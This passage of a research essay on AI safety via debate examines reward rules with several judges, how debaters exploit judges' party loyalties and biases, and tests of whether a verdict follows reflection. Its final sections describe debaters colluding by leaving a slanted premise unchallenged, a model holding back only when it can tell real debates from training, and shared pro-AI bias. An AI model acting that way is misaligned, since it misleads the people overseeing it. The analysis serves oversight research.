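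It is hard to make the game zero-sum again. If developers subtract the opponent's reward from each debater's own, argument A is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and argument B is worth 50 − 48 = 2, so A is better again. The difference always equals the sum of the two vote shares minus 100, so it ranks arguments exactly as the average does.

Another zero-sum version would declare a winner only if one debater had a majority in both camps, and a draw otherwise. This gives a losing debater a reason to divide the judges. A debater heading for 40% in each camp would lose, but it could earn a draw by using a party cue that changed its shares to 80% and 10%. Under the lower-share rule, the same cue would cut its reward from 40 to 10. Giving up the zero-sum game may therefore be worth the risk, although Irving and colleagues' case for honest debate depends on the game being zero-sum. Nobody seems to have trained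 debaters under the lower-share rule yet.

Such a rule also needs many votes. With ten judges in each camp and an argument that would convince half of each camp as a whole, the lower of the two camps' shares would average only 41%, because at least one camp's sample usually falls below half by chance. Training takes thousands of debates, so developers would probably use models that imitate each camp. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, models with human personas poorly imitated the individuals they played.

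### Four objections to bridging

A debater can please both camps by saying very little. Nobody will object to a promise that the council will consider everyone's needs and review the traffic figures. Assigning each debater a side limits this, because judges still have to vote for or against the ban, but a debater can retreat to defending a ban that applies only on Sunday mornings. Community Notes partly addresses the problem by letting raters say that a note was unnecessary. According to R Street Institute, this was raters' most common criticism of AI notes. Debate judges could similarly say whether an argument had helped them decide.

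A second problem is that a true claim loses if one camp refuses to accept it. Suppose a table shows that the shops around the square did well after the ban. It convinces 85% of one camp but only 25% of the other, whose leaders have said for months that the shops are failing. A vague remark that the effects on trade are complicated convinces 45% of each camp, so it wins under the lower-share rule, 45 to 25. The missing election notes show that this happens in practice, and it could do more harm in debate. When X withholds a note, the post stays as it was, but rewarding the vague remark trains the debater to leave out the table.

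Someone also has to choose the camps. X's system uses a single scale of viewpoints, but Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found a second division in 212.9 million ratings, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second scale and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, people on the same political side can disagree deeply about whether to trust a health agency, and a single scale cannot show that an agreement between them crosses a divide. In the car-ban debate, developers could balance conservatives against liberals, drivers against cyclists, or the centre against the suburbs, and each choice could produce a different winner.

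Finally, a debater can learn to make appeals that each camp understands differently. One camp may hear "This city should look after its own" as loyalty to neighbours, while the other hears it as care for vulnerable people. Such appeals are easiest to make if the debater can address the camps separately, so all judges should read the same transcript. The opponent should also be able to ask what a phrase means. Neither precaution helps with a bias that both camps share. If conservatives and liberals in the city centre equally resent suburban drivers, an appeal to that resentment counts as bridging.

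### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that a group at Google DeepMind trained directly to find statements that people with different views will accept. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these rankings to simulate an election and returns the winning statement. The participants criticise that statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

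The experiments had 5,734 participants in the UK. In one of them, people preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about how the system compares with professionals. The system's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average compared with 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. Groups were less divided after using the system, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions.

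*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. This suggests that predicting each person's reaction and combining the predictions fairly matters more than skilful writing. The system represented majorities and minorities in proportion at first, but gave minorities too much weight after the critiques. A predecessor had tried several ways of combining scores, including one that counted only the most dissenting participant, much as the lower-share rule counts only the less convinced camp. Such scores give people a reason to exaggerate their dislike of a statement, and in debate they would give a veto to a camp that rejected everything.

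The results show that a model can learn to write statements both sides accept, which seemed the least certain part of a bridging rule. They don't show that people would still accept those statements on reflection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with letting people reason for themselves. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system, moves people further from the reasoning by having AI representatives deliberate for them, because reading and writing take so much of their time.

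### Juries with independent and shared errors

A jury is a simpler way to involve several judges, since it only requires counting votes. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes, but it can amplify a bias they share.

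A short calculation shows both effects. Here, a "right" verdict on a question of value is one the jurors would endorse on reflection. In the middle column, each juror has a 70% chance of reaching it, independently of the others. In the last column, a debater has found an appeal that misleads most people, so each juror has only a 40% chance.

| Jurors | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
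|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

A jury can do better than a single juror in early tests but worse after debaters are trained. Suppose three quarters of debates are ordinary and jurors are right 80% of the time, while the rest involve a bias the jurors share and they are right 40% of the time. Across all debates, a single juror is right 70% of the time and a jury of nine 80%. If training then teaches debaters to steer every debate towards the shared bias, a single juror's accuracy falls to 40% and the jury's to 27%.

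Juries of language models are little more accurate than single judges because the models make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges, and that the best single judge beat the panel. By the standard formula, nine judges would be equivalent to two if their errors had an average correlation of 0.44. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Carro and colleagues' human juries gained a few percentage points from voting, so people's errors may be somewhat more independent.

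On the car ban, nine judges from the same neighbourhood could be worse than one. A mixed jury is safer, but if its members vote by majority, the larger camp can still decide every case. A bridging rule prevents that, though the jury will sometimes reach no verdict.

### Limiting what debaters know about the judge

Hiding the judge's age, party and past verdicts is easy, and makes it harder for a debater to target the few people who respond to a particular appeal. The immediate benefit may be small, since personal details barely helped the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiment, but the rule matters more over many debates in training. It also has to cover the judge's questions, which can reveal a good deal about her. If she can't ask any, she may never hear about what matters most to her, but another model could reword her questions before the debaters see them. Hiding these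 details does nothing if the same language model judges every debate, since the debater learns its leanings from the rewards alone.

Random assignment goes further by drawing the judge from a large pool after the debate has finished. The debater then has to write for everyone in the pool, and no judge has to hear the same debater for months. On X, by contrast, users choose which notes to rate, which makes it easier for members of an organised group to rate the same note. But random assignment is not a bridging rule. If the judge is equally likely to come from either camp, a debater wins 55% of the time with argument A and 51% with argument B, so it will choose A. If four fifths of the pool come from the first camp, A wins 76% of the time. Random assignment also makes the rewards noisier, so training needs more debates.

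### Limiting what debaters can say

The case for removing party cues is stronger, since party labels had large effects in Druckman's experiments. A filter could delete the names of parties and politicians before the judge reads the transcript. But the judge would then lose a useful shortcut when a leader knows something the debaters can't explain. The filter would also miss many other signs of a speaker's politics. Elbouanani and colleagues' model judges favoured left-wing speakers because of the reasons those speakers gave, which a filter couldn't delete without removing the debate itself.

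Developers could instead leave the appeals in and let the opponent point them out. The opponent might say that the remark about suburban drivers leaves out the frail residents and tries to make the judge angry. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, a second AI conversation undid much of the harm, which suggests that people can benefit from such a correction. But the correction has to come before the verdict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) traces many wrong verdicts to judges who ended a debate too early, sometimes right after changing their minds, and suggests requiring one more round.

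Debaters would surely misuse the right to accuse. DeepMind's critic learned to criticize sound solutions, and Laprevotte cites evidence that Community Notes users disproportionately flag posts they disagree with. A penalty for failed accusations would help. If a debater gained 0.1 when a separate judge upheld its accusation and lost 0.2 when she rejected it, accusing would benefit the debater on average only if the chance of success was above two thirds. But the separate judge has political loyalties too, and may see manipulation mainly in the side she opposes.

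Output limits stop a debater from winning by writing more, as DeepMind's critic did until the researchers restricted it. They also favour arguments that take fewer words. The debater needs about ten words to blame suburban drivers, while its opponent may need fifty to explain who the other drivers are. Limiting the number of claims, with extra room for replies, would be fairer than a single word limit, but someone would have to decide what counts as one claim.

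Accuracy requirements work better when a program or a person checks them than when they are only instructions. Before an AI writer can publish on X, at least 95% of the links in its 50 most recent notes must work, and another model checks whether the notes address a post's claims without adding opinions. Checking links would also be useful in debate, but screening out opinions would go too far, because it would remove fair appeals to loyalty along with unfair ones. Checks on sources can let through true statements that mislead, and they can also exclude true claims. DiResta found that many government websites block bots, so her system often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published.

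### Splitting the case into narrow questions

Narrow sub-questions help most with facts, but even a small factual question can divide people politically, as in Kahan and colleagues' protest experiment. But the jurors in that experiment knew what the protest was about. Developers could instead give each factual question to a separate judge who doesn't know which side the answer would help. A judge asked only whether revenue rose or fell at a row of unnamed shops would have no political reason to prefer either answer.

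This deprives judges of context. A judge who doesn't know that the street was closed for repairs that year may misread the takings, and if she learns why the question matters, she may guess which side her answer helps. Once separate judges have settled the effects on trade, air and frail residents, someone must also combine their answers by deciding how much each effect should count, and a judge's values matter most in that decision. A panel from both camps could make it under a bridging rule. Unwelcome facts would then be less likely to be rejected under the rule, because the panel would receive them as settled, although its members could still disbelieve them.

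Some of the other rules are harder to combine. A tight word limit leaves a debater little room to explain how an opponent has manipulated the judge, and a filter that removes party names may also delete the sentence the debater wants to complain about. Drawing one judge at random again rewards debaters for their average score across judges, which a bridging rule was meant to replace. To keep the bridging rule, developers would have to draw and pay several judges from each camp for every debate.

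## Tests of whether a verdict follows reflection or identity

Developers who adopt a bridging rule or a filter need to find out whether it works, but they have no answer key to check verdicts against. They can change something that should make no difference to a reflective judge and see whether her verdict changes, or give her a better chance to reflect and see whether she keeps her verdict.

Asking judges for their reasons is simpler but reveals much less. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective mystery. In most of the debates one side used slanted rhetoric, such as jargon or logical fallacies, and only 30% of the judges could identify that side afterwards. Model judges' explanations often omit such influences too, and mentioning them does not remove the bias. In *The Judge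 Who Never Admits*, about half of two models' explanations on factual questions mentioned the labels "old" and "new", yet swapping the labels still shifted the models' choices by more than 30 percentage points.

### Swapping party labels

To test for party loyalty, developers can take a finished debate and state at the top which party backs each side. Half of the judges, chosen at random, read that their own party backs side A and the other party backs side B. The rest read the same arguments with the parties swapped. Developers can avoid inventing party positions by choosing issues on which each party has politicians on both sides.

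Suppose there are 200 judges in each group. Side A wins 62% of verdicts when it carries the judge's own party label and 48% when the labels are swapped, a difference of 14 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of just under 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 24 points.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 experiments, so the labels very probably changed some verdicts. If the true difference is 14 points, at least 14 of every 100 judges would have voted differently with the other label, and more if some judges reacted against their own party. Random assignment also removes most of the prior-belief objection, because both groups start with the same beliefs about the car ban.

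The result does not show that those judges were unreasonable, because following a party can be sensible. To check whether they had sensible reasons, developers could tell all the judges that the parties chose their positions before any of the evidence in the debate existed. Those who did should then mostly stop following the party, but judges acting out of loyalty might continue.

The result also does not show which verdict is closer to the one the judges would reach on reflection. If the label would help either side equally, the logistic model implies that A would win 55% of unlabelled debates, but confirming this requires a third group that sees no labels. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an experiment without such a group. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.359 out of 1 when the text carried the name of the anti-war group CODEPINK, and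 at 0.639 when it carried that of the College Republicans. CODEPINK's name may have lowered the rating, or the College Republicans' name may have raised it. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names, so a label's effect in one debate does not reliably predict its effect in another.

Loi also argues against ignoring sources altogether. A conservative institute's argument for a carbon tax may be better evidence than the same argument from an environmental group, because the institute has more to lose by making it.

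Finally, a label swap detects only the effect of the labels. The remark about suburban drivers stays with the same side in both versions, so a debate could pass this test even if its verdict depends on resentment.

Comparing two debate formats takes many more judges than testing one. Developers would need about 1,600 judges in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new format had halved the label effect from 14 points to 7.

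### Rewriting the transcript

Identity appeals within the arguments need a different test. An editor or a language model removes the identity language from a transcript but keeps the reasons, and new judges give verdicts on the edited version. If A's share of the verdicts falls, the identity language was probably helping A.

Deciding what counts as a reason is difficult. "These commuters treat our city as their car park" can become "most of the drivers live in the suburbs" without losing much. But removing the story of the old market because it appeals to loyalty would also remove a good argument for the ban. Supporters of each side should therefore check that the rewritten version still makes their case.

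Rewriting can also change a text's length, clarity and tone. *RATE* (2024), which describes a method for studying the models that score AI systems' answers in training, accounts for these changes by rewriting the text a second time to restore what the first rewrite removed. Suppose A wins 62% of the time with the original transcript, 50% with the identity language removed, and 55% with it restored. The fair comparison is between the two rewritten versions, which suggests that identity language added 5 percentage points. The other 7 points probably came from side effects of rewriting.

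Liu and colleagues ran the closest experiment on AI debate, but they added slanted rhetoric instead of removing it. They had a model rewrite one side's speeches in plain debates to use one of four tactics: jargon, fallacies, greater length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to what they hear first. The slanted side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving a tactic from one side to the other would have twice that effect, so the comparable figure in the party-label example is 7 points, not 14.

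This is good evidence that presentation can sway human judges even when an opponent replies, but it doesn't measure the effect of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so lengthening a speech was not purely a change of style. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect on its own, and none appealed to party or moral values.

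### Comparing verdicts across camps

Developers can also show the same debate to conservatives and liberals. If 70% of conservatives and 45% of liberals vote for the ban, their votes probably depend partly on politics. But the gap could come from different values that each camp would keep after long reflection, or from different beliefs about traffic. Agreement between the camps is also only weak evidence that the verdict follows reflection, since both may resent suburban drivers.

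Asking judges for a verdict both before and after the debate shows whether the debate widened the gap between two camps, but a wider gap could come from either identity or reflection. In the experiment on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, people moved apart because they followed their parties. In Sniderman and Theriault's experiments, hearing considerations on both sides made people follow their own principles more closely, which could also widen the gap.

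Adding an unlabelled version of the debate makes the comparison more useful. If the camps agree without party labels but split with them, the labels caused the split. If they split without labels too, party cues are not the whole explanation. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern to the first when four language models rated 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when the statements had no named source, but much less when they did.

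### Asking again after a delay

A judge who voted in anger may change her mind once she calms down. Developers can ask for her verdict again two weeks later to see whether it has changed.

The effects of good arguments also fade, however. The AI persuaders that outperformed expert humans relied heavily on facts, and most of their effect had disappeared five to ten months later. A judge who has forgotten the traffic figures may go back to her old opinion without having reconsidered anything. Rereading the transcript would refresh her memory but also expose her to the same appeals again. Conversely, she may repeat her first verdict only because she remembers giving it.

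Some judges also change their answers at random. If 15% on each side do so, A's share falls from 62% to 58% even if no one reflects. Developers therefore need a comparison group that reads the rewritten transcript and also votes twice. A much larger drop among judges who read the original transcript would suggest that its identity language had only a temporary effect.

### Telling judges how a debater persuaded them

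A judge reflectively endorses her verdict only if she would keep it after learning how the debater won it. The direct test is to tell her how and then let her revise the verdict. She might be told, for example, that the debater made its remark about suburban drivers because people loyal to the city respond to it. Experiments with AI persuaders suggest that the result would not be easy to interpret, whether she changed her verdict or kept it.

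Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who received no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label saying that it was an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who read beforehand that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and saw its instructions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had also found that AI labels did not make written messages less persuasive, in a study of 1,601 Americans.

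Those instructions told the chatbot to build a logical case from facts and evidence, not to appeal to emotion, so disclosure halved the effect of a persuader that was supposed to use fair methods. People who saw the disclosure also looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, so better scrutiny may explain part of the drop. Either way, a judge who withdraws her verdict after a disclosure may not have been exploited.

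Debate judges already know that both speakers want to win, so a disclosure would inform them only about the specific tactic. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested such a warning in three studies with 1,767 people. The warning was a popup stating that a political advertisement seemed to be tailored to the viewer. It lowered ratings of the advertisement's persuasiveness by only 0.03 to 0.06 on a five-point scale, while advertisements that did not match the viewer's personality scored 0.15 to 0.22 lower than those that did. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. A judge who keeps her verdict after a disclosure may likewise have given it little thought.

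In both experiments people saw the disclosure before the message. There is less evidence about disclosure after the message, which is when a debate test would provide it. The correction that reversed people's new conspiracy beliefs in Costello and colleagues' experiments also rebutted the false claims, so disclosure alone may not explain the reversal. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions, and telling them about the bias afterwards made no difference. The study had 2,582 participants, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

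A disclosure can also become an identity appeal. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, and tested the effect of warning them that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. A strongly worded warning made ChatGPT, which was instructed to be truthful, 28% less effective at correcting their views (95% interval 16% to 40%), and people argued back more. The warning may have appealed to their party identity. Telling a judge that an argument "targets conservatives" could similarly make her reject it out of loyalty, even if it is sound.

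Developers can control for such reactions by giving another group of judges an equally detailed disclosure about a fair argument, such as that the debater mentioned the old market because loyal residents respond to it. If 12% of judges withdraw their verdict after the disclosure about suburban drivers and 10% after the one about the market, most are reacting to the disclosure itself. If the figures are 12% and 2%, exploitation better explains the withdrawals.

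### Asking judges to state the losing case

A judge who has weighed both sides should be able to explain the one she voted against. Developers can ask her to write a short case for it, then mix her text with others by people who hold that view. Other supporters of the view rate all the texts without knowing who wrote them. If they think hers misses their point, she may have rejected a caricature of their position.

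A judge may also score low because she writes badly or has a poor memory, so she should write the winning case too and have its supporters rate it. A large gap between her two scores is stronger evidence than a low score on the losing case alone.

A good score is weak evidence of reflection, because a judge can understand the losing case perfectly and still vote with her party. She might also have copied phrases from the transcript. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem and examined whether their test of models measured reasoning or merely format, and whether the source text mattered at all. Copying would be harder if judges wrote without the transcript and answered an objection that neither debater had raised. No published experiment seems to have tried this test with people judging AI debates.

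### Telling exploitation from reshaping

None of these tests shows whether a debater used the judge's values or changed them. To find out, developers need to measure her values separately, for example with a moral foundations questionnaire before her first debate and again some weeks later. They also need her verdicts on unrelated cases, such as whether to replace an old theatre with a clinic, and a comparison group whose debates did not include the appeal being studied.

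| | Verdicts on unrelated cases stay the same | Verdicts on unrelated cases change |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured values stay the same** | The debater used her existing values, fairly or unfairly | The questionnaire missed a change, or she learned something relevant to both cases |
| **Measured values change** | She may only be answering the questionnaire differently | The debater probably reshaped her values, for better or worse |

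The unrelated cases matter because questionnaires can be poor predictors of decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared language models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. The questionnaire placed the models on a left-right scale, but their positions did not predict their votes. In another study, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models' measured politics changed when the questions appeared to come from a progressive or conservative researcher. People may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking, so the questionnaire should look unconnected to the debates.

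A change of mind on an unrelated case doesn't always come from values, either. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, arguing for or against one conspiracy theory also shifted belief in others that nobody had discussed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) looked for such an effect one to two months after conversations about the attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk, and found it in some analyses but not others. People may simply have learned to be more sceptical of conspiracy claims. The theatre case is a better test because it shares no facts with the car ban.

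Developers should follow the same judges for months rather than measure their values after each debate, because the effect of a single debate would be too small to detect in practice. If one debate moves the average judge by 0.01 standard deviations, developers would need more than 150,000 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the change builds up to 0.42 standard deviations, the level calculated earlier for one debate a day, about 90 judges in each group would be enough.

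### When reflection depends on what came first

A harder objection to every test that gives judges more time or information is that a judge's conclusion on reflection may depend on which arguments she encountered first. If so, a delayed or informed verdict is still a better proxy than a hasty one, but there may be no single reflective verdict for it to approximate.

Speaking order matters in the short run. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the first speaker's party influenced the direction of debates between language models with assigned political identities. Neither result shows whether the effect persists after reflection.

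Developers can test whether reflection leads judges to the same verdict by randomly varying the order of the speeches and then giving all judges the same time, information and disclosures. If the order shifts verdicts by 20 points at first but only 2 points a month later, the judges have converged on reflection. If the gap is still 20 points, developers have reason to doubt that these judges would reach one answer on reflection, and they should not train a debater as if they would. Even a small gap would not prove that there is one such answer, because the judges had met many arguments about cities, cars and loyalty long before the experiment.

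The best reply to the objection is that several imperfect proxies that agree tell more than one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that identity decided a debate, and that each test gives a positive result 70% of the time if it did and 30% of the time if it did not. One positive result raises the probability to 70%. Three raise it to

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

but only if the tests make independent errors. If careless judges would fail all three, the second and third results add little. A label swap, a rewrite and a delayed verdict make a good combination because they tend to go wrong for different reasons: sensible trust in a party, side effects of editing, and forgetting.

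Agreement between tests is less reassuring if a debater has changed the judge's values, because she may then sincerely endorse the verdict. Developers would still need their measurements of her values from before her first debate.

The tests would also become less reliable if developers used them to set the reward. A debater rewarded when judges keep their verdicts after learning which appeals it used could learn to choose appeals that judges don't mind learning about, whether or not those appeals are fair. Developers should keep some tests out of training and use them only to audit the finished debaters.

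## Debates about AI itself

Unlike in a debate about a car ban, AI systems that debate whether AI deserves moral consideration, should have more authority or needs less oversight belong to the group under discussion. Both debaters may have a stake in the answer, or share a bias from their common training. Either could lead one debater to leave the other's slanted premise unchallenged.

Suppose the city council now asks whether an AI system should dispatch ambulances without a human dispatcher's approval. In a year-long trial, dispatchers checked every decision and ambulances arrived sooner than before. The debater arguing for the change assumes from this record that the system will do as well alone. That premise is slanted, because the dispatchers may have caught the system's worst mistakes.

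### What a zero-sum reward prevents

Suppose the opponent wins 60% of the time if it attacks this premise and 40% if it does not. Attacking earns it more reward on average, so it would hold back only if it had also acquired a preference for a verdict in favour of AI. Holding back lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of that verdict by the same amount, so it would have to value the verdict more than a win. The debaters' preferences may not be zero-sum even though their rewards are.

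This kind of collusion is easier than most because only one debater has to hold back, while the other argues its side as usual. But training discourages it, since a debater that holds back gets less reward. The preference would probably survive only if the model could tell training from debates with real consequences and held back only in the latter. The models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study readily abandoned their own views to suit a judge, which suggests that such preferences are usually weaker than an instruction to win. But those models also won more often when they defended their own views, so a debater might argue badly against AI without meaning to.

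Debaters can leave a shared bias unchallenged without any preference or coordination, because the opponent never thinks of the objection. Training can reinforce only what a debater tries. If the opponent would attack the premise in one debate out of 10,000, and training includes 5,000 debates on such questions, there is a 61% chance that the attack never comes up. If it does come up but the judge shares the bias, the attack loses and training makes it rarer.

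Irving argues that debate works only if each debater knows what the other knows, which is easiest to ensure with two copies of one model. Developers could instead use another company's model as the opponent, though a different or weaker model may be unable to answer some arguments. Similar debaters can hide less from each other but are more likely to overlook the same things.

The debaters could also share a bias against AI. If developers have trained both to support human oversight, the debate may leave out how many patients die while a dispatcher confirms an address.

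### Evidence that models favour AI

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two products, two research papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people / models | GPT-3.5's text: people / models |
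|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% / 89% | 29% / 66% |
| Papers | 61% / 78% | 49% / 60% |
| Films | 58% / 70% | 57% / 56% |

The gap between people and language models in their preference for GPT-4's text is 2.7 for products, 0.8 for papers and 0.5 for films on the logistic model's scale. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the language models are now old. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may have been responding to something other than AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, point out that the human texts were real, and that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts.

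A judge's preference for model-written prose should mostly cancel out when both debaters are models. It would matter if developers had a person argue against giving AI more authority and a model judge the debate. Choosing a judge from another company might not help, because the five models studied seem to share the preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

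*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether 11 recent models favour AI as a subject, which is different from liking a model's prose. When asked for five investments, careers, fields of study or start-up ideas, the models included AI in 75% of their lists and usually ranked it first. But the questions were about the best or most promising options at present, and such wording encourages models to mention AI.

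Their other two tests compared the models' estimates with official records. Changing a job's title alone to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by 10%, although the AI jobs in these matched pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and certificates from AI programmes by 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models erred in the same direction on both tests, so replacing one debater with a rival company's model might leave the bias in place.

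These errors concern jobs and degrees, and the researchers had switched off or minimised the models' reasoning. A model that overrates AI careers does not necessarily treat AI as deserving rights. In the ambulance debate, the more likely problem is that both debaters would overestimate how well the system will perform. Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a survey-based study by Bojic and colleagues (2025), in which language models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence. That study is closer to the question of authority, but it measured stated attitudes rather than arguments.

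### What the public thinks about AI's status

Human judges mostly start from the opposite position. According to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 85% of Americans surveyed in November 2026 wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI (AI that can feel). Yet 64% said that sentient AIs would deserve respect. At least 49% must therefore have both wanted AI to be subservient and said that sentient AIs would deserve respect (85 + 64 − 100 = 49). Each debater could appeal to something the same judge already believes.

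Americans' sympathy for AI has declined. Support for AI welfare standards has fallen from 59% to 51% since 2021, when 75% thought sentient AIs would deserve respect. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that 31% of respondents to the same survey support legal rights for AI. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and people who flatly oppose it.

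That divide does not yet follow party lines closely. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on pace, with about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans saying that AI was developing too fast. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) found a smaller gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying so, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, so the gap may not have grown.

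Regulation and rivalry with China divide people more clearly. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties share the concern but differ on regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but many people, especially Trump voters, also wanted to stay ahead of other countries. A debater arguing for less oversight could therefore tell a conservative judge that caution helps China, and its opponent could tell a liberal judge that speed harms workers and the environment.

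Appeals to loyalty to humanity persuade judges from both parties, so a bridging rule that balances conservatives against liberals would not discourage these appeals and might even reward them. Developers would also need to balance judges by their attitudes to AI.

If developers recruit judges who are comfortable with chatbots, the panel will probably be more sympathetic to AI than the public is. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public, people who used generative AI more often were more supportive of protecting AI systems' welfare.

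### Persuading people about AI

A debater can also influence the judge by how it describes an AI system. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, a survey on legal protection, cites findings that people give more moral consideration to an AI described as able to feel. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments that test how describing a fictional assistant, Corion, as autonomous or sentient affects people's moral concern, sense of threat and support for bans. In the ambulance debate, one side could call the system a tireless colleague and the other a machine that answers to nobody, even if they agreed about everything it does.

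Direct evidence on AI persuaders is limited. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports one experiment in which language models tried to persuade people and another in which they tried to reverse other models' attitudes on controversial topics.

Results from debates on other controversial topics may not apply to debates about AI's own rights or authority, because the AI debater seems to have an interest in the outcome. A judge might discount an AI's case for AI rights as she would a landlord's case against rent control. She might also give extra weight to an AI that argues against AI, since people who argue against their own interests usually seem sincere. Neither reaction is justified if developers assigned the sides. Telling the judge that the sides were assigned might help, but it would not reveal a slant that both debaters share.

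### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A public argument in November 2026 shows how many moral appeals each side can make. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a view among some employees of the AI company Anthropic that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI is better than they are at saving lives, for example by finding cures or averting disasters. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

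Opponents appeal to freedom and human dignity. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its report. Castro suggests the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric implies.

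Framing a debate about an AI dispatch system as a question of lives saved or of free will makes compromise look shameful. A judge who wants a dispatcher to approve each decision seems willing to let patients die under the first framing, while a judge who accepts the faster system seems to be giving up something sacred under the second. Neither framing helps a judge decide which calls a dispatcher should review.

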